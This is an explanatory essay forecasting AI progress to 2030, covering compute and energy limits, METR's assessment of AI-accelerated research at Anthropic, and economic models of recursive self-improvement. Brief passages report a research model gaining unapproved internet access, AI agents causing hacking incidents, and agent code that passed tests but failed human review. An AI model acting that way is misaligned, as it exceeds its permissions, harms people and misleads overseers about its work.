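Both measures have risen while companies rapidly increased the computing power they used. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether electricity, chip manufacturing, data and latency (delays as information moves through a large system of chips) would limit this growth. It concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, likewise finds that the main trends can continue until then. The most credible reasons it gives for a departure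 from these trends are a change in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a shift in how AI is made, such as the automation of research.

In more recent figures, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training can outgrow the supply of chips if companies train for longer or take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Taking all of it would give them three to five times as much. That would last about two years, because training needs roughly double each year relative to supply.

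Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that overall construction of computing capacity would have to accelerate for training compute to keep growing fivefold a year. If it doesn't, training compute might grow fivefold in 2027 and then 2.5-fold in each of the next two years. The largest runs at the end of 2029 would then be about 31 times today's size, instead of 125 times.

Slower growth in training compute would slow progress without stopping it. If software efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse used, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. Progress would be about a quarter slower if each doubling of effective compute raises ability by a similar amount. The slowdown could be worse if researchers also lacked chips for experiments, since software would then improve more slowly too.

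Electricity limits how much computing power companies can put in one place. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of electrical power, enough for roughly a million American homes. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site at the end of 2029 would have about 39 times as much computing power as today's and, with today's chips, would use as much electricity as some 40 million homes. More efficient chips would reduce that figure, and companies can spread training over several sites, but this trend looks unlikely to last.

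Construction also takes time. Epoch AI has argued that computing power will grow more slowly as projects become larger and take longer to build. A company that wants to see results from one data centre before paying for one ten times the size must wait for the first to open. But builders have moved faster than Epoch expected in that analysis. Epoch then expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but in November 2026 it projected that the site would reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Epoch now estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that will matter in 2029 must be under construction by the end of 2027.

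### Data

The internet holds only so much text for pretraining. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, argues that modern designs use it up faster than older estimates implied. The operations needed for a training run are roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of the model's parameters that are active at any one time and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. An influential earlier result held that a model should train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Many newer models activate only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, and the analysis suggests that 240 tokens per active parameter may be best for these.

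A run of $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations, which it describes as possible in 2026, would then need about 1.7 trillion active parameters and 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, many of them low-quality. The data needed grows with the square root of computing power, so if computing power grows fivefold each year, the data needed more than doubles.

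Companies that run short of natural text can train on the same text more than once, put more computing power into reinforcement learning, or generate artificial text. Jerry Han's study found that artificial text had already helped to improve pretraining data. A shortage of natural text would make further scaling less effective, but there is little sign that it would end progress before 2030.

### Money

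Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, and Epoch finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years of that growth would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year.

Anthropic's revenue has so far kept up with the growth in spending. According to Fortune, the company's securities filing of November 2026 reported revenue of $17 billion for the same quarter, 47% more than in the previous quarter. At that rate, revenue would reach 4.7 times its current level in a year, enough to support fourfold growth in spending. But quarterly growth had slowed from 144%, and after another slowdown of that size, revenue would fall far behind spending.

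Capital spending on AI across the whole industry was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026. The amount of computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 49% more of it each year, so spending on chips has to rise by about 68% a year to sustain that growth. If spending on buildings and power equipment rises at the same rate, the total would be nearly $5 trillion in 2029, more than Japan's economy produces in a year.

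Companies increasingly borrow money to build data centres. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and that the Bank of England considered AI borrowing a growing risk to the financial system. If lenders lose confidence, construction could slow well before physical limits slow it. This would delay superintelligence less if it were due in 2027 or 2028, because companies have already paid for many of the data centres that would train it.

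### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies or governments could also choose to slow down. OpenAI briefly did so twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

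Dario Amodei called in September for a voluntary worldwide slowdown by all the leading AI companies, after AI agents caused several hacking incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Mowshowitz describes a follow-up essay in which Amodei sets out what AI legislation should contain and lists steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

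Short pauses hardly affect the extrapolation. If the whole industry had stopped for the 11 days of OpenAI's September pause, the four-month trend would give a horizon about 6% shorter at the end of 2029. A full year's halt would cut the horizon to an eighth, from 19 working years to about two and a half. This could overstate the effect, because data centres would probably keep growing during a halt in training, and companies could use the extra capacity to catch up afterwards.

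Many forecasts, now including the AI Futures Project's, leave out deliberate slowdowns. One good reason is that evidence about chips and benchmarks bears more on how fast AI could advance than on what governments will permit. Another is that a forecast can influence the decision it would have to predict. For example, a government that believes superintelligence is two years away may act to prevent it.

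Forecasts that leave out political intervention are difficult to correct afterwards by applying a single chance of a slowdown. Politicians have the most reason to intervene if AI advances quickly and causes alarming incidents, and the least if progress is slow. The chance of a slowdown is therefore probably highest in the futures where superintelligence would otherwise arrive before 2030.

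## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Extending past trends to 2030 would give dates that are too late if AI has begun to speed up its own development. Outsiders can hardly measure this speedup, because a few companies do most of the research and keep it secret. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unusually close look at its research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the assessment's main findings and its list of evidence. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and counts of new code. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic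 turned down a few of METR's requests for data and kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express lists three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the assessment, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for a released model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. The unreleased models'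 scores do not fit that explanation.

After weighing the scores against its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. That range is rightly wider than the statistical interval, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for the chance that they measure the wrong thing.

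METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. People still direct the work, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that AI cannot yet contribute much on its own to the most important stages of training, but Anthropic researchers described early signs that this could soon change.

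The result surprised many of the people best placed to judge it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. A bias towards finding an acceleration therefore seems unlikely to explain METR's result.

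### From a doubling to a factor of 1.7

The AI Futures Project needs a narrower number for its model, the speed-up that comes from AI alone. Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7. The obvious way to get there from METR's two estimates is

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

This calculation treats causes of faster progress as factors that multiply. AI contributes a factor of 1.74, everything else contributes $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15, and the product is 2. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed would instead give 1.8. The published figure of 1.7 is closer to 1.74, which suggests but does not prove that the group multiplied factors.

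The uncertainty in METR's estimates matters far more than which method the group used. If the overall acceleration is 1.3 and AI's share is still 80%, AI's factor is 1.23. If the acceleration is 3 with the same share, AI's factor is 2.4. If the acceleration is 2 but AI caused only half of it, AI's factor is 1.41. The group's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 depends heavily on a number that could be almost anywhere between 1.2 and 2.4.

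Anthropic's researchers already used AI during the comparison period, 2024 and 2025, so METR measured the effect of having better AI help, not of having AI help at all. AI's full contribution is probably a little larger than the calculation implies.

A doubling in the speed of progress is also more extreme than it sounds, because training compute did not grow any faster. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures from early 2025, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. If ability rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, progress at twice the speed requires effective compute to grow by 13.5², or about 182-fold, each year. If chips still supply a factor of 4.5, software has to supply a factor of about 40 instead of three.

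Software may have improved that much, but that would be astonishing. It seems more likely that part of the rise in scores came from something this simple accounting leaves out, such as more training on tasks like those in the benchmarks.

### Other explanations for the scores

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview that preceded METR's assessment, raised two doubts about Anthropic's numbers. The first was that Mythos might be a bigger model than Anthropic's earlier ones, in which case the jump could be temporary. METR's access to the company's computing records largely answers this. The second, which is harder to dismiss, was that Anthropic might tune its models more to its internal benchmarks than to the independent ones that Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI's public index shows Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of the earlier trend, but one model is weak evidence against this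 doubt.

Another problem is the kind of task in the index. The three measures that show an acceleration in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models by trial and error. Another test, WeirdML V2, showed no similar acceleration. Models take it without external tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI warns that this test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. METR has the same concern about checkable tasks and says its estimate may therefore overstate the true improvement.

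Someone who thinks, as Patel does, that AI research consists largely of well-specified tasks can accept this limitation of the estimate and still expect the research to go faster. The limitation is a much more serious problem for anyone who treats the doubling as progress towards an AI that outperforms lawyers and biologists.

METR also suggests that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would be a recovery. But METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration if AI is taking over still more research tasks.

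Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic's redactions to the roughly 100-page report removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than what was published. He may be right, but researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence even with access to it.

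Anthropic's earlier public statements were more modest. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains. METR reviewed both the public report and a private version and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. The August claim may still have been literally true, since a 1.7-fold speedup from AI is less than twofold.

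### Why staff reports mislead

Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them far more than this. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, those using its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Todd reports that in February the median answer for Claude Opus 4.6 was 2 times.

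Even if staff report their productivity gains accurately, research progress does not speed up by the same factor. A researcher who uses AI to set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result. More researchers with more ideas also compete for the same chips. A twelvefold gain in productivity and a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress could in principle both be correct, but only if experiments and computing power severely limited the company's progress.

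The reports are probably also too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the staff's estimate from spring 2026 literally. On that reading, Anthropic would be as well off without any AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings, without tiring. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely. Greenblatt estimated a gain of about 1.6x, and members of the AI Futures Project told Todd that their estimate was similar.

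Greenblatt's figure is hard to reconcile with the later one. If staff were 1.6 times as productive in spring, and overall progress speeds up by less than staff productivity does, AI could not have made progress 1.7 times as fast at that time. Either AI became much more helpful over the summer, or one of the estimates is wrong. The unreleased models make the first explanation plausible.

METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain may not carry over to the company. In May, METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report had criticised an earlier staff survey in that report for its sample size, coarse answer options and question framing.

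Estimates of how much AI helps can depend heavily on how the question is worded. People often use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra chart or a tidier script, so they produce more without adding much value. When METR surveyed AI users in spring 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Under one wording, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates.

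### What the trials found

The best evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 (its abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

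One possible reason is that AI code needed a lot of cleanup. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a separate experiment in which an AI agent attempted a small set of the same tasks alone. Its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review.

The developers in the trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they were really working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but an error of the same size would reduce the staff's twelvefold estimate to eightfold. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size, and it could easily be larger for people who run many agents at once and never do the same job without them.

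METR has tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers kept work out of the trial because they expected AI to speed it up. That left the tasks where AI helped least, which partly explains the follow-up's low estimates of 1.04 to 1.2. Many developers also had several agents working at once, so the hours spent on any one task were no longer very informative.

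METR said AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more, in a statement quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. No published trial has measured the effect of the models Anthropic was using in October.

### Counting code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI agents became common. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, since an AI can write long code as easily as short code.

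Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless thinks the figure is very informative. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and applies several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research. In all of them, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's productivity. Others at METR disagree.

A simple example, which is not one of Kwa's models, shows why coding can matter so much. Suppose 1% more code adds a third of a percent to research output. Eight times as much code, with all other work unchanged, then multiplies output by $8^{1/3}$, or 2. If coding matters more, the gain is larger. But if half of the new lines add nothing, the effective increase in code is only fourfold, and the gain falls to about 1.6, the same as Greenblatt's estimate. Kwa's result depends mainly on the assumption about code quality, which Anthropic's own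 warning calls into question.

The various figures are easy to confuse because people call all of them AI's "speed-up":

| What the figure describes | Date | Times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | Spring 2026 | 8 |
| Productivity according to Anthropic's staff | October 2026 | About 12 |
| Speed of work according to METR's survey | Spring 2026 | 3 |
| Value of work according to METR's survey | Spring 2026 | 1.4–2 |
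| Productivity of Anthropic's staff according to Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | About 1.6 |
| Anthropic's progress on benchmarks, from all causes | Since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's progress, from AI alone | November 2026 | About 1.7 |

Only the last two describe how fast AI itself is improving, which is the quantity that matters for a forecast of superintelligence.

### Other measures and other companies

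By June 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. On the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A 52-fold speedup of the test code does not show how much cheaper a real training run becomes, because engineers have usually optimised the real code already.

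The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads is much smaller than the share of code it writes. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's graph of research automation and projects that Claude will be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027. People were therefore still leading most of it in autumn 2026.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

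The contrast with Anthropic shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how fast a company is progressing. AI writes most of the code at both companies, yet only Anthropic appears to be progressing much faster. Anthropic may have better models for research or may use them better. They also measure progress with different indexes, so part of the difference may not be real.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, sounded much more optimistic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. His statement and the October report could both be true if AI's help grew quickly during the autumn, or if it only made up for ideas getting harder to find and so kept progress steady. The October report deserves more weight for now because it included measurements.

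OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks show growing ability but don't measure the overall speed-up. An agent that fails half its tasks can still save a lot of time if failures are easy to spot, so the same success rate could mean a large speed-up or a small one. The company says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

### Choosing experiments

If chips limit research more than coding does, AI could help most by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI does this in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts.

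That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A 2.3-fold lead is about 1.2 doublings, so on this trend AI would have matched the experts' best attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI is gaining research taste. However, eight tasks are a small sample. Choosing experiments for a frontier training run also requires knowing which small-scale results will still hold at a thousand times the size.

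AI does worse when it has to judge proposals without seeing any results. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers compared them. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's answer an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, chose that answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experienced researchers' own first impressions matched other researchers' choices only 53% of the time. A low score could therefore mean that AI is bad at judging research, or that nobody can judge such proposals well until someone has run the experiments.

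## Whether faster AI research would keep accelerating

If AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress but never helps more than it does now, the company will make four years' worth of progress in two. That would be a one-time increase in speed, similar to what a company gets from hiring more researchers. An intelligence explosion requires the speed to keep rising, with each improvement in AI bringing the next one sooner.

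*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI able to design better AI might not cause an intelligence explosion. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement also takes more research because the easiest ideas are found first. Progress accelerates only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty does. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, because it could design even better machines.

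### The feedback model

Most work on this question uses the growth formula behind MacAskill and Moorhouse's century-in-a-decade estimate, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI software:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta E^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is software quality, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power, and the left side is the growth rate of $A$. $E$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. As before, a lower $\lambda$ means more duplicated work, and a higher $\beta$ means new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. On that measure, $A$ doubled about every nine months.

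While people do the research, $E$ depends on how many of them companies hire. If AI did all of it on a fixed stock of chips, $E$ would rise in step with $A$, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing $E$ with $cA$, where $c$ is the stock of chips, gives

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Growth now speeds up as software improves if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually state the condition for speeding up as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda / \beta$ is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

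Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta - \lambda}$ times as long as the one before. With $\lambda$ at 0.75 and $\beta$ at 0.5, $r$ is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.84 of the time of the last. The time for unlimited doublings, measured in units of the first, is then

$$1 + 0.841 + 0.841^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.841} \approx 6.3$$

If the first doubling took six months, software quality would become infinite in a little over three years. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is still 0.5, $r$ is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so progress gradually slows.

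If $r$ is somewhat below 1, though, progress slows only gradually. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take 13.9 times as long as the first doubling when $r$ is 0.8, compared with 5.2 times when it is 1.5. If research is already very fast when AI takes it over, an $r$ somewhat below 1 still allows enormous progress.

Software cannot become infinitely good, so even in the accelerating case, the acceleration must eventually stop. A fixed set of chips can store and process only so much information, and many parts of the software can be improved only so much. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, for instance, engineers can make it at most twice as fast. Time is another limit. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in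 five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The formula leaves out these limits, so it cannot show whether growth would level off before superintelligence or far beyond it.

### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can observe $\lambda$ and $\beta$ directly, but their ratio, $r$, is easier to estimate. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty. Then $r$ equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort.

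Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers measure how much each change improves its play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an $r$ of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

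Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Its central estimates of $r$ were above 1 in all four, but it gives the chess result more weight because it had only an average rate of improvement for each of these fields and measured effort by the number of published authors. For the American economy as a whole, estimates of $r$ are only about 0.25 to 0.32, so software research seems to bring unusually high returns.

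*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists two further estimates that Tom Davidson worked on. Davidson and Daniel Eth compared how quickly software doubled in several fields with the growth of research inputs, and got a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision data and got a central estimate of 1.2.

Language models are the most relevant case. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers on language processing and deep learning, which gave an $r$ of 1.89. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff, which grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and its computing power, which grew by a factor of about 3.7. Training efficiency tripled each year. With computing power weighted at two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an $r$ of 0.96. Both measures leave out outside research that companies draw on.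 Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise the estimate.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, argues that the efficiency of running AI matters more here than the efficiency of training it, because running efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency gains is based mainly on the decline in the computing that openly available models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with three estimates of training efficiency, this implies that efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff numbers at leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so $r$ comes to 1.07.

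| Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | Not given |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language model papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

All but one of the ranges include 1, and the exception relies on paper counts, which are a poor measure of the effort that goes into a frontier model. The data fit runaway acceleration about as well as acceleration that gradually fades.

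### How strong the feedback is now

These estimates describe what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps enough for the acceleration to sustain itself without more chips or people.

They take $r$ to be about 1, since software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. For progress not to slow, each doubling of efficiency must therefore double research effort. A doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each additional point must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

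The actual figure has probably been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools may not have helped engineers at all. If AI had since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff estimated in spring 2026, the productivity gain would be 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger.

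Newer figures do not clearly change this. Estimates by Anthropic's staff rose from 4 to about 12 between April and October. If the company's best model gained 14 points in those six months, twice the industry's recent pace, the estimates rose by about 8% per point.

However, the threshold is much less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. Using that estimate would raise $r$ to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7% a point, which the feedback would already meet. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the calibration a loose first draft and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

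### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

The main objection to an intelligence explosion is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. A million AI researchers might have excellent ideas but spend most of their time waiting to test them. How much this matters depends on substitutability, the extent to which more thinking can make up for less computing power.

Davidson works through the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics:

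$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$Y$ is the speed of software progress, $K$ is computing power and $L$ is research labour, each set to 1 at the start. A lower $\rho$ means that labour is a poorer substitute for computing power. When $\rho$ is below 0, progress has a maximum speed that no amount of labour can exceed. This table shows how much faster progress becomes if labour increases and computing power stays the same:

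| Increase in research labour | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times | 6 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 15 times | 5 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 times | 6 times |

The right-hand column matches an estimate for American factories. Epoch AI has used that estimate to argue that a shortage of computing power could end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

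Estimates from factories may be a poor guide to AI research. Davidson notes that they usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. When Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

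Ryan Greenblatt adds that the formula gives absurd results from other starting points. His example is a company with today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. With $\rho$ at −0.4 and the same equal weights, the formula implies that no number of extra researchers could make progress more than about six times as fast. Real companies clearly progress far more than six times as fast as that company would. This is a good argument against treating the sixfold limit as a fact about today's companies, but it does not show where the true limit lies.

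Evidence from AI companies is limited. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024 to examine how they changed their mix of researchers and computing power as relative prices changed. In the baseline version, the two were strong substitutes. But if progress depends on experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, computing power could still hold research back. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

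Other work suggests that large experiments do matter. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence that software has improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. If the best algorithms only help at large scale, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually stop benefiting from new algorithms. The pattern could also exist because researchers expected to have more chips every year and so looked for algorithms that suit large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different algorithms and find them.

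A shortage of chips could also lower $r$. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power. They calculate that if extra AI labour can only partly make up for fixed computing power, the effective $r$ falls by two-thirds, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

Davidson's best reply is that better software reduces the compute that research experiments need. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability also lets researchers run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Labour and experiments would then grow together, and Ho and Whitfill's reduction would not apply. Researchers can also choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. *TasteVal* is early evidence that AI can do some of this.

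This reply fails if the important experiments must be nearly as large as the largest training runs. Davidson points out that the largest runs have grown much faster than the total supply of chips, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago, yet software progress did not slow. This is evidence against a severe bottleneck, but a milder one is still possible because the number of researchers also grew enormously and may have made up for the shortage.

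Davidson thinks $\rho$ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of computing power makes little difference until AI labour has grown by several factors of ten. In a quick personal estimate from 2025, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective compute by 100,000 in less than a year, but said further research could easily change that estimate.

### Training time and the last human tasks

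New training algorithms help AI do research only after a company has used them to train a new model. If $r$ is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes less than six weeks, which could be shorter than the training run needed to benefit from it. The company could shorten its training runs, but halving a run's length gives up one doubling of effective compute. Training time would therefore limit the most extreme speeds but might not prevent a large acceleration.

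Some improvements to AI systems need no new training run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), suggests that AI agents will do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, because they can test changes cheaply. They may do worse at pretraining, where testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive.

Uneven help of this kind could produce a temporary speedup instead of continued acceleration. Suppose pretraining accounts for half of the research effort needed to reach some level of ability. If AI eliminated the rest of that effort but did not help with pretraining, the total would only halve. Progress would be very fast for a while and then slow to the pace of pretraining research.

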